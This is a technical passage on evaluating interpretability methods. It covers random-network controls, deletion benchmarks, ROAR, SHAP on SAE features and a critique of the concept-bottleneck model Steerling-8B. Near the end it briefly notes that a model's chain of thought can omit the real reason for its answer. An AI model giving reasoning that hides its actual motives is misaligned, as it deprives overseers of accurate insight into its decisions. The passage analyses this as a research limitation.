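Controls that use random networks can take a lot of computation, but others take less. A researcher can rotate the hidden states at random or randomise only one block of layers. Instead of the network, Hewitt and Liang's control tasks randomise a probe's labels, and the frozen autoencoders of Korznikov and colleagues randomise part of the explanation. Each control rules out a different source of undeserved success, so a researcher has to choose one that matches the claim.

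### What a random network can't show

Passing a randomised-network control shows that training changed what the method reports, but, like passing a control task, it doesn't show that the model uses what the method found. A method can also fail the control when the information is present. The layers of BERT that didn't beat the random networks at part-of-speech tagging still contain part-of-speech information, because much of it is in the embeddings and survives a pass through random layers. The probe correctly finds the information in those layers, but its result isn't evidence that training taught them anything.

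An explanation of a random network can be faithful. A feature that responds to "trainers" may correctly describe an untrained model's hidden states, since each word has a fixed embedding and random layers may preserve much of that structure. Occlusion also gives correct scores for removing single words from a random network's input, because it removes each word to compute its score. A faithful method should work on any network, so it doesn't need to do better on a trained one. A randomised network is an appropriate control for the claim that a network learned something, but swapping the scores is a better control for the claim that certain scores predict the effects of certain interventions.

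### Deleting the highest-scoring inputs

Many published tests of attribution methods are deletion benchmarks. They remove the inputs in order from highest score to lowest and run the model after each removal. A method does well if its ranking makes the model's output fall quickly.

These benchmarks have the same validity problem as perturbation methods, because they evaluate an explanation by running the model on altered inputs. For example, models A and B from the discussion of baselines differ only on reviews with neither word of praise, which their training set lacked. A gives these reviews a logit of 0, B gives them −3, and a third model, C, which is otherwise identical, gives them 5. The table shows the average logit after the first, second and third removals from the review with all three inputs. A lower average counts as a better ranking.

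| Order of removal | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| "excellent", "superb", director's name | 0.67 | −1.33 | 4 |
| director's name, "excellent", "superb" | 1.33 | 0.33 | 3 |

None of the three models uses the director's name, so the ranking that puts it last is correct. That ranking does better by 0.67 on model A and by 1.67 on model B, but worse on model C. The result depends entirely on how each model handles a kind of review its training never covered.

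In 2019 Hooker and colleagues proposed a remedy called ROAR ("remove and retrain"). It removes the highest-scoring inputs from every example in the training and test sets, trains a new model on the altered data, and measures how much accuracy falls. The new model was trained on examples with gaps, so its outputs on them are no longer extrapolations.

But the scores describe the original model, and ROAR tests a retrained one. Suppose "excellent" and "superb" always occur together in the reviews, and the original scorer relies only on "excellent", with logit 2x1. The faithful scores for the two words are (2, 0). ROAR deletes "excellent" everywhere and trains a new scorer, which can learn the same predictions from "superb". Accuracy wouldn't drop, so "excellent" would be rated unimportant. The false scores (0, 2) would get the same result, because ROAR would delete "superb" and the new scorer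 could use "excellent".

ROAR therefore measures whether the removed inputs carried information about the correct answer that the remaining inputs lack. This can help someone decide which data to collect, but it describes the dataset rather than the model being explained. The gaps left by the removed inputs can also reveal the answer. If an explanation marks "excellent" in positive reviews and nothing comparable in negative ones, the new model can learn that a gap means a positive review.

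Masked fine-tuning avoids this mismatch, but only developers who control the model's training can use it. An auditor can still use alterations that are likely to have occurred in training, such as replacing one sentence with another natural one, and repeat the test with several replacements to see whether the conclusion changes.

### Attribution scores for SAE features

The intervention test also works for scores on SAE features. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) used GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) and an SAE with 32,768 features. They trained two probes, one linear and one with a hidden layer of 32 units, to tell positive from negative film reviews using the features at the last token. They then scored the features with SHAP, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input (measured from an average baseline),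 and with the probe's own weights.

For the causal test, they raised one feature at a time in GPT-2 by about half of its typical activation, a gentler edit than most steering, and measured the change in the difference between the logits for "wonderful" and "awful". The baseline was GPT-2 running on the unedited SAE reconstruction, so reconstruction error didn't count as an effect. The table gives rank correlations between scores and effects over 116 features. Importance compares only their sizes, while direction also accounts for their signs. An asterisk marks correlations that remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

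| Probe | Score | Importance | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | SHAP, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input | 0.256* | −0.054 |
| Linear | Probe weights | 0.096 | 0.410* |
| With hidden layer | SHAP | 0.279* | −0.157 |
| With hidden layer | Integrated Gradients | 0.278* | −0.046 |
| With hidden layer | Gradient times input | 0.197 | −0.031 |
| With hidden layer | Size of probe weights | −0.011 | – |

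For a linear probe, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input are the same formula, so they share a row. For the probe with a hidden layer, these three methods correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80, but none correlated with the measured effects at more than 0.28. An auditor who took agreement among the methods as confirmation would be overconfident, because methods that share a baseline and a gradient can agree for reasons unrelated to the model.

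The weak results for direction have a more specific cause, at least for the linear probe. In a single sentence, SHAP gives feature j the score

wⱼ (xⱼ − μⱼ),

where wⱼ is the probe's weight, xⱼ is the feature's activation and μⱼ is its average activation over 100 background sentences. Xie and Al-Moubayed then averaged the scores over 2,000 other sentences from the same dataset. Both sets are random samples of the same reviews, so the average of xⱼ − μⱼ should be close to zero. Its sign depends mostly on whether the 100 background sentences happened to activate the feature more or less than usual. The averaged scores would therefore say little about direction even if every weight had the right sign. The weights themselves, which don't cancel in this way, did best.

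Xie and Al-Moubayed report as a main finding that scores for individual sentences predict direction better than averaged scores do. Among features active in a sentence, the correlations for the linear probe were 0.144 for the sentence's own scores and −0.311 for the averaged ones. Most of the gap comes from the negative correlation of the averaged scores, and 0.144 is still weak.

The SHAP scores also explain a linear probe, while the test measures GPT-2's behaviour. The scores exactly predict how the probe's output changes when someone resets features to their background averages, so they can fail to predict GPT-2's behaviour only because GPT-2 doesn't compute with the probe. Xie and Al-Moubayed chose this design because people usually want to know about the language model. But the result is mainly evidence against reading an explanation of a probe as an explanation of the model underneath,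 and only weak evidence against SHAP.

They also built a test in which the cause was known, using 100 pairs of sentences for each of two edits. One edit deleted the only sentiment word in a sentence, and the other added a short clause such as "it was wonderful". SHAP identified the changed features with an AUROC of 0.792 after additions but only 0.520 after deletions (0.5 is chance). They suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features. The position of the sentiment word may also explain the gap, because the added clause puts it next to the last token, where the study reads the features, whereas a deleted word could have been anywhere in the sentence.

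The pairs also provided a check on the measurement. The "wonderful" and "awful" logits moved in the right direction for 77% of deletions and 70% of additions. This is better than chance, but a measure that gets the direction of a known change wrong about a quarter of the time will also blur the effects of single features. The study covers one small model, one layer and one task, and in random draws of only 20 features at a time, none of its correlations remained significant after correction.

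### Judging an explanation by its usefulness

A developer may only need an explanation to help with a task, such as finding errors or predicting the model's next answer, whether or not its scores match the results of a set of interventions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is sympathetic to this standard, and it is often the right one, for example when a probe only has to filter reviews by sentiment.

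Success on the task can be mistaken for evidence about the model. The sentiment probes did much better than guessing on trained BERT, but they did about as well on random BERTs. Their accuracy justifies using them as filters, but not concluding that BERT learned about sentiment in training. A study of whether explanations help people also needs a control group that receives shuffled explanations, in addition to a group that receives none, since people may do better because the highlighting makes them read more carefully.

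Usefulness tests also need a measure of uncertainty. Suppose an auditor uses an explanation to predict whether a model will answer yes or no to 20 new questions, and gets 14 right. Someone tossing a coin would do at least that well about 6% of the time. If the auditor tries ten useless explanations on separate sets of 20 questions and keeps the best, there is about a 45% chance that it will score at least 14. The auditor can check whether the chosen explanation works by testing it again on questions that weren't used to choose it.

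## Does training a model to be explained remove the failures?

All the tests so far start from a finished model. A developer who controls training can instead try to build a model whose explanations have to be faithful. Guide Labs attempted this with Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model. The company's announcement, *Steerling-8B* (23 February 2026), describes it as "the first interpretable model" that can trace each token it generates to the input, to human concepts and to training data. Madsen and colleagues make a smaller claim in the technical report that followed in June. They write that they took the elements of their recipe from earlier work, tied each one to a formal condition and applied it at this scale. The measurements of Steerling-8B are the developer's own.

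### Concept bottlenecks

The design goes back to concept bottleneck models, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020 for classification. The network first predicts a set of human-named concepts, then predicts the answer from those concepts alone. If the last step is linear, the answer's logit is a weighted sum of the concept activations. For example, a film-review scorer might give "praises the acting" an activation of 0.9 and "complains about the length" an activation of 0.2. With weights of 2 and −1, its logit would be 1.8 − 0.2 = 1.6, and anyone could change an activation and recompute the logit by hand.

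A short list of concepts can't cover everything in ordinary text, so Ismail and colleagues (2024) added a group of unnamed concepts to generative models to capture whatever the named ones miss. Steerling-8B does the same.

### Five conditions

Madsen and colleagues call a model inherently interpretable, for a given kind of score and a given intervention family, if its training produces models that meet five conditions, two of which are the familiar agreement and validity:

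1. Nativeness: the variables that receive scores are part of the computation that produces the output.
2. Agreement: the scores predict the effect of each intervention to within the tolerance ξ.
3. Validity: training covered the interventions.
4. Interpretation: the description that people read for each variable is accurate about what the variable encodes.
5. Coverage: the scored variables account for at least a share ζ of the prediction, and the explanation reports the rest.

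The first three are about cause and effect inside the model, and the last two are about what a person can learn from the explanation. Madsen and colleagues stress that the definition covers only the chosen scores and interventions. It doesn't require anyone to understand every part of the network.

### Learning what a missing word means

Steerling-8B is a masked diffusion model. Training replaces a random share of the tokens with a mask token, and the model learns to recover the originals, whereas an ordinary language model learns to predict the next token from the ones before it. Steerling-8B works on blocks of 64 tokens. Each token can draw on its whole block and all earlier blocks, and each block gets its own masking rate.

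Earlier work on masked fine-tuning added masks after pretraining, but Steerling-8B was trained with them from the start. Guide Labs also masked the user's prompt during instruction tuning, to keep masked prompts within the training distribution. Replacing a word with the mask therefore produces the kind of input the model was trained on, which removes the main objection to perturbation methods.

Training covers some masked texts much more thoroughly than others. In the last 150 billion tokens of base training, which Guide Labs calls mid-training, the masking rate varied evenly between 5% and 95%. At those rates only about one block in 1,600 keeps all its tokens, so texts of several blocks with only one word masked were rare. The definition of validity doesn't set a minimum for how often a masking pattern must appear in training, and a model may well handle rare patterns sensibly, but the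 guarantee is weaker for them than "trained" suggests.

Heavy masking also damaged the model. During pretraining, the typical masking rate rose from 20% to 80%, and the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by about a quarter from its peak. Mid-training returned to an even spread of masking rates and added better data, and the score rose from 29.8% to 46.4%.

A trained mask also leaves the problem of redundant words, such as "excellent" and "superb" in the same review, as it was.

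### Scores for input words

Madsen and colleagues define a token's score as its removal effect, the drop in the logit when the mask replaces that token. But they compute the scores using Integrated Gradients with the mask as the baseline. The model was trained only on the two ends of the path from the mask to the token, since no training input mixes a word with the mask, although they describe the whole path as states the model was trained on.

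Their formula doesn't specify what happens to the other tokens along the path. If they stay fixed, the score approaches the effect of removing a token as the number of steps grows, so Integrated Gradients would be a slow way to estimate what one extra run measures exactly. If all the tokens move together, as in the standard version, the scores can still be wrong about single removals, as they were for the toy scorer. The theorem about complete and linear methods applies to this version too, because it doesn't depend on whether training covered the baseline.

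### Splitting a logit into concepts

The main addition to the network is a concept module between the last hidden state h and the output. It gives each of 33,732 named concepts an activation between 0 and 1, and each concept has its own direction in the space of hidden states. The sum of these directions, weighted by their activations, is the known part k̂. The module does the same for 101,196 concepts without names, which gives the unknown part û. The residual is whatever remains, ε = h − k̂ − û. Because the logit for output y is a weighted sum of the entries of the hidden state, it splits into three contributions:

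ℓ_y = k̂ · W_y + û · W_y + ε · W_y.

We can add such a module to the toy scorer, whose weights for "positive" are (2, 0). Suppose a review has the hidden state (1, 1). A named concept, "praise", has direction (1, 0) and activation 0.9, and an unnamed concept has direction (0.6, 1.6) and activation 0.5.

| Part | Vector | Contribution to the logit |
|---|---|---|
| Known ("praise") | (0.9, 0) | 1.8 |
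| Unknown | (0.3, 0.8) | 0.6 |
| Residual | (−0.2, 0.2) | −0.4 |
| Total | (1, 1) | 2 |

If we set the activation of "praise" to 0 and hold the other two parts fixed, the logit falls by exactly 1.8, as the split predicts. Agreement therefore holds with a tolerance of zero for edits of this kind. It doesn't hold at that tolerance for edits to the text, because removing all the praise from the review lowers the logit by 2, not 1.8.

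This exactness is easy to get because the residual takes up whatever the concepts miss. Madsen and colleagues point out that the three parts always sum to h. This would hold even if the directions were random or the names were wrong. A sparse autoencoder with an error term, fitted to the last hidden state of an ordinary model, splits the logit just as exactly. Unless someone edits a concept, the finished model makes the same predictions as it would if h went straight to the output, so the case for nativeness rests on what training did to h.

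Training did push the model to use the concepts. It trained the known activations to match labels and the unknown part to capture what the known part left out. It also randomly dropped the residual, 10% of the time in pretraining and 30% later, to keep the model from relying on it.

The split starts at h, however, and doesn't explain the 32 layers that compute h. Two models that compute the same last hidden states in different ways would have identical concept scores. A user who learns that "praise" contributed 1.8 doesn't learn which words activated the concept or whether earlier layers used it at all. A concept can also contribute to a logit without affecting the prediction if it raises every logit equally.

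In the LessWrong post *simulus shortform*, simulus compares the design to a diffusion model whose final hidden states pass through a sparse autoencoder, and objects that training on concept labels could make a model look interpretable without the concepts having any causal effect on its decisions. This is wrong about the last step, where changing a concept's activation does change the logits. It is a reasonable concern about the earlier layers, which might reach a decision by other means and then activate a matching concept at the end. The comment doesn't test this, and the measurements from Guide Labs don't settle it either.

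### How much do the concepts cover?

Guide Labs measures coverage as the sum of the absolute values of the two concept contributions, divided by the sum for all three contributions. For the toy example, this gives (1.8 + 0.6) / (1.8 + 0.6 + 0.4) = 0.86. On real text, coverage averaged 0.876 for the base model and 0.893 for the version trained to follow instructions, so the residual accounts for about 12% and 11% of the total. The software documentation describes the residual as a "small correction term".

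These figures combine known and unknown concepts. In the toy example, contributions of 0.2 from "praise" and 2.2 from the unnamed concept would also score 0.86, although "praise" would explain very little. Madsen and colleagues don't report the known share separately. After mid-training, each token's split uses at most 32 known and 128 unknown concepts, so up to four-fifths of the concepts in an explanation may have no label.

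Large contributions that cancel out can also raise the coverage score. Suppose the known concepts contribute 10, the unknown ones −10 and the residual 2. The score is 20/22, or 0.91, although the concepts' contributions sum to zero and the logit equals the residual.

Guide Labs trained a small model with and without a residual. Without it, coverage was 1 by construction, but accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of completing a text sensibly, was about 31% instead of 36%. The company kept the residual. How much accuracy a larger model would lose without one is unknown.

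The unknown concepts and the residual carry part of every prediction, so Guide Labs' *Steering Interpretable Language Models* overstates what the module does when it says that it "forces every prediction through human-interpretable concepts". Researchers can name some unknown concepts later. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) describes ones for British spelling, typing errors and broken characters. But a name given after training is a post-hoc explanation, and it needs the same tests as the name of a sparse autoencoder feature.

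### Where the labels come from

To get labels for the known concepts, Guide Labs split 6.6 million documents into 44 million short passages and had a language model tag each one. Guide Labs then grouped about 14 million distinct tags into clusters, discarded the incoherent clusters, and had the language model name the rest. Merging near-duplicates left 33,732 concepts, and a classifier labelled the whole training text with them.

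The labels show that a concept occurs somewhere in a passage, but not at which word. Training therefore compares each label with

1 − (1 − k₁)(1 − k₂)(1 − k₃)…,

where the k's are the concept's activations at the masked tokens of the passage. One token with an activation near 1 is enough to match a positive label. So are 100 tokens with an activation of 0.03 each, because 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰ is about 0.95. A concept can match its labels without being tied to the words that express it.

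Guide Labs had people check the names. Nine annotators saw lists of words that were unusually common in passages with a given concept. They judged the list to form a recognisable concept in 55% of responses and to be incoherent in 17%. Eight annotators then rated names for 34 of the concepts without knowing where each name came from. Machine-written names averaged 3.98 out of 5, names written by other annotators averaged 3.50, and names of similar but wrong concepts averaged 2.72 or less.

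These results support the names as descriptions of groups of passages, but the fourth condition requires each name to accurately describe the variable inside the model. The closest check had a language model, Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, rate how well each concept's name fits the tokens that the concept's direction raises most. The average rating was 3.77 out of 5, where 3 means that the tokens partly represent the concept and 4 means that they mostly do. The check isn't independent, because the same model had also named the concepts.

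### When a concept carries more than its name

Concept leakage occurs when a variable matches its label but also encodes something else. Madsen and colleagues trace the idea to 2021 work by Mahinpei and colleagues. Their example is a variable named "sports" that also holds information about gender.

Suppose the variable "sports" has an activation of 0.9 in passages about women's sport and 0.7 in passages about men's, and each unit of activation raises the logit of "she" by 5 more than the logit of "he". The difference of 0.2 then raises the logit of "she" relative to "he" by 1, which multiplies the odds of "she" over "he" by about 2.7. The explanation gives the correct contribution of "sports" to each pronoun, and editing the variable has exactly the predicted effect. It therefore meets agreement, but it fails on interpretation because someone who sees only the name has no reason to suspect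 that the variable helps to choose the pronoun.

Training naturally produces leakage, because a model can predict words better by packing extra information into the activations. To discourage this, Guide Labs at first replaced the model's own activations with ones taken from the labels, and later did so half the time. It had phased out the replacement by the end of mid-training, since no labels exist when people use the model. The final stages of training lacked this main safeguard against leakage.

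The training also penalises statistical overlap between the known and unknown parts. Leakage is still possible, because the two parts don't overlap if the information about gender is only in "sports". The penalty was also less effective after instruction training, when the measured overlap rose from 1.55 to 2.86.

Madsen and colleagues argue that a fixed list of concepts also helps when equally good models have different explanations, because explanations from every training run use the same vocabulary. This makes the explanations easier to compare, but they can still differ. Two runs may give "sports" different contributions to the same sentence, and the unknown concepts have no fixed meaning across runs.

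### Steering

If the concepts are the model's own, changing one should change the output predictably. But Guide Labs steers by adding the concept's direction to the hidden states at the masked positions in every layer from a chosen one onward, rather than by editing an activation in the concept module. The additions accumulate, and the later layers respond to them in ways the split doesn't predict. Zero-tolerance agreement therefore doesn't extend to the intervention people would actually use.

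Steering worked poorly at first. Guide Labs scored texts for 72 concepts from 0 to 2 on both how strongly they expressed the concept and how well they read. The table also gives the harmonic mean of the two scores, which is low if either one is low.

| Model and method | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, no steering | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| Pretrained, concept described in the prompt | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
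| Pretrained, steered | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| Mid-trained, steered | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

About a third of the concepts in the pretrained model never became active, however strong the steering. Madsen and colleagues explain that the additions used for steering were out of distribution because they never occurred in training. The architecture had built-in concepts, but it failed on validity for the same reason that replacing a word with a zero vector does.

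Guide Labs responded by training the model on the intervention, in four short phases that added concept directions to the hidden states and rewarded the model for activating the concept and producing words associated with it. In a smaller experiment that isolated these phases, quality rose from 0.989 to 1.139 but the concept score rose only from 1.208 to 1.244. Much of the gain in concept expression seems to have come from the rest of mid-training. Even afterwards, steering scored about the same as describing the concept in the prompt had scored before.

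To suppress a concept, Guide Labs also subtracts its contribution from the logits, but only for tokens that the concept raises. Without that limit, suppressing a concept for academic publishing promoted unrelated tokens such as "problem" and "breakpoints", because the concept's direction affects many words that its name doesn't suggest.

### Similar training data

Steerling-8B also comes with a search tool that finds training passages similar to an output. Madsen and colleagues state that it measures similarity, not causal influence, because estimating what the model would have done without a passage is impractical at this scale. However, Guide Labs' March 2026 post *Alignment Without Retraining* describes tracing an output to the training documents "that shaped it". The method can't support that claim, because a passage may resemble an output that the model would have produced without it.

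Madsen and colleagues' criterion is that the search for similar passages should use the model's own representations. Instead, a separate embedding model encoded the 11 billion passages, and a small network translates Steerling-8B's hidden states into the embedding model's space. A close match therefore depends on two networks that play no part in producing the output.

### What it costs

Madsen and colleagues report that Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of the average benchmark score of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much compute. The averages in their tables support this for the base model but not for the instruction-following version.

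| Version | Steerling-8B (%) | Average of comparison models (%) | Best comparison model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, seven benchmarks | 51.6 | 57.8 | 67.3 |
| Instruction-trained, six benchmarks | 33.6 | 45.4 | 55.4 |

The base model is about 11% below the average and the instruction-trained version about 26% below. Neither gap shows how much interpretability reduces performance, because the models also differ in data and compute. Measuring that would require an 8-billion-parameter model with the same training but no concept module, and the tables don't include one.

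Guide Labs trained smaller models with and without the module and fitted curves to their losses. It concluded that the module raises the loss by a small amount that doesn't grow with scale. The curve for models with the module predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling-8B, and the measured loss was 2.72. This is encouraging, but Steerling-8B used about 250 times as much compute as the largest of those experiments. The module's share of the parameters shrinks as models grow, and is about 4% at 8 billion parameters.

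Outsiders can check some of this because Guide Labs released the model with software to run it. They can edit concepts, mask words and compare the results with the scores. The release didn't include training code, which makes it much harder to train a twin or see how far the concepts vary between runs.

### Building new models or studying existing ones

In the best-known case for interpretable models, Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that high-stakes decisions should rely on them instead of on explanations of opaque models. Steerling-8B gives that argument some support for language models. Replacing words with masks no longer gives the model unfamiliar input, and the effect of editing a concept at the last step is known in advance. No post-hoc method can guarantee either property for a model whose training it didn't influence. A lender or hospital that can choose its model has good reason to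 want both.

Even with models like Steerling-8B, people will still need to study ordinary models. Most language models in use predict the next token and have neither a trained mask nor a concept module, and an auditor can't retrain them. A list of concepts fixed before training may also miss the behaviour that a safety researcher most wants to find. The forum objection matters in practice too, because a signal becomes less useful as an independent check once a developer trains on it.

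The recipe's conditions apply to scores for words and concepts, not to written reasoning, so a chain of thought from Steerling-8B could leave out the real reason for an answer as easily as one from any other model. Fine-tuning for consistent self-explanations addresses that problem separately, but its training target is doubtful. Finding out how Steerling-8B's 32 layers arrive at their last hidden state still requires probes, patching and other post-hoc methods.
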